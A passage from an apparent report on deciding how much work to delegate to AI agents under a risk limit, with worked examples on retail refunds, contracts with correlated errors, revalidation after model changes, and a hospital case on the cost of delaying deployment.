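By stopping faults earlier, the retailer can delegate more refunds sooner than it could by waiting for better records. If the bad months come from faults that would otherwise run for 30 days, stopping them within 10 days would let it delegate roughly three times as many refunds under the same limit.

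Contracts, the next class, have an expected shortfall of $328,000 on their own. But if their errors are independent of the refund errors, their marginal contribution to the total is only about $110,000, because the two classes seldom have their worst months together. Once refunds have filled the $1 million limit, the retailer would have to take back about 53,000 refunds a month from the AI to make room for contracts. Those refunds bring in about $148,000 and the contracts $100,000, so the retailer should wait to delegate contracts until the limit rises.

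If the contracts shared the refunds' common factor and had the same latent correlation, they would add more than $1 million and use up the whole limit by themselves. The retailer should therefore repeat the calculation whenever it moves a class to another model. Nagaraj and Lee also treat any new version of the base model as a reason to revalidate an agent.

The rule is least reliable when waiting also does irreversible harm. Suppose a hospital's staff miss 10 seriously ill patients a week, and an AI assistant working without approval would miss 4. The harm from a missed illness can be irreversible, so the rule would keep the assistant out until clinicians were ready to approve its decisions. If that took six months, staff would miss 156 more patients than the assistant would have. The Government of Canada has officials state what would happen if they didn't deploy a system, such as slower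 or poorer service. A hospital should go further and count its staff's irreversible mistakes in the same way as the AI's before deciding that waiting is safer.
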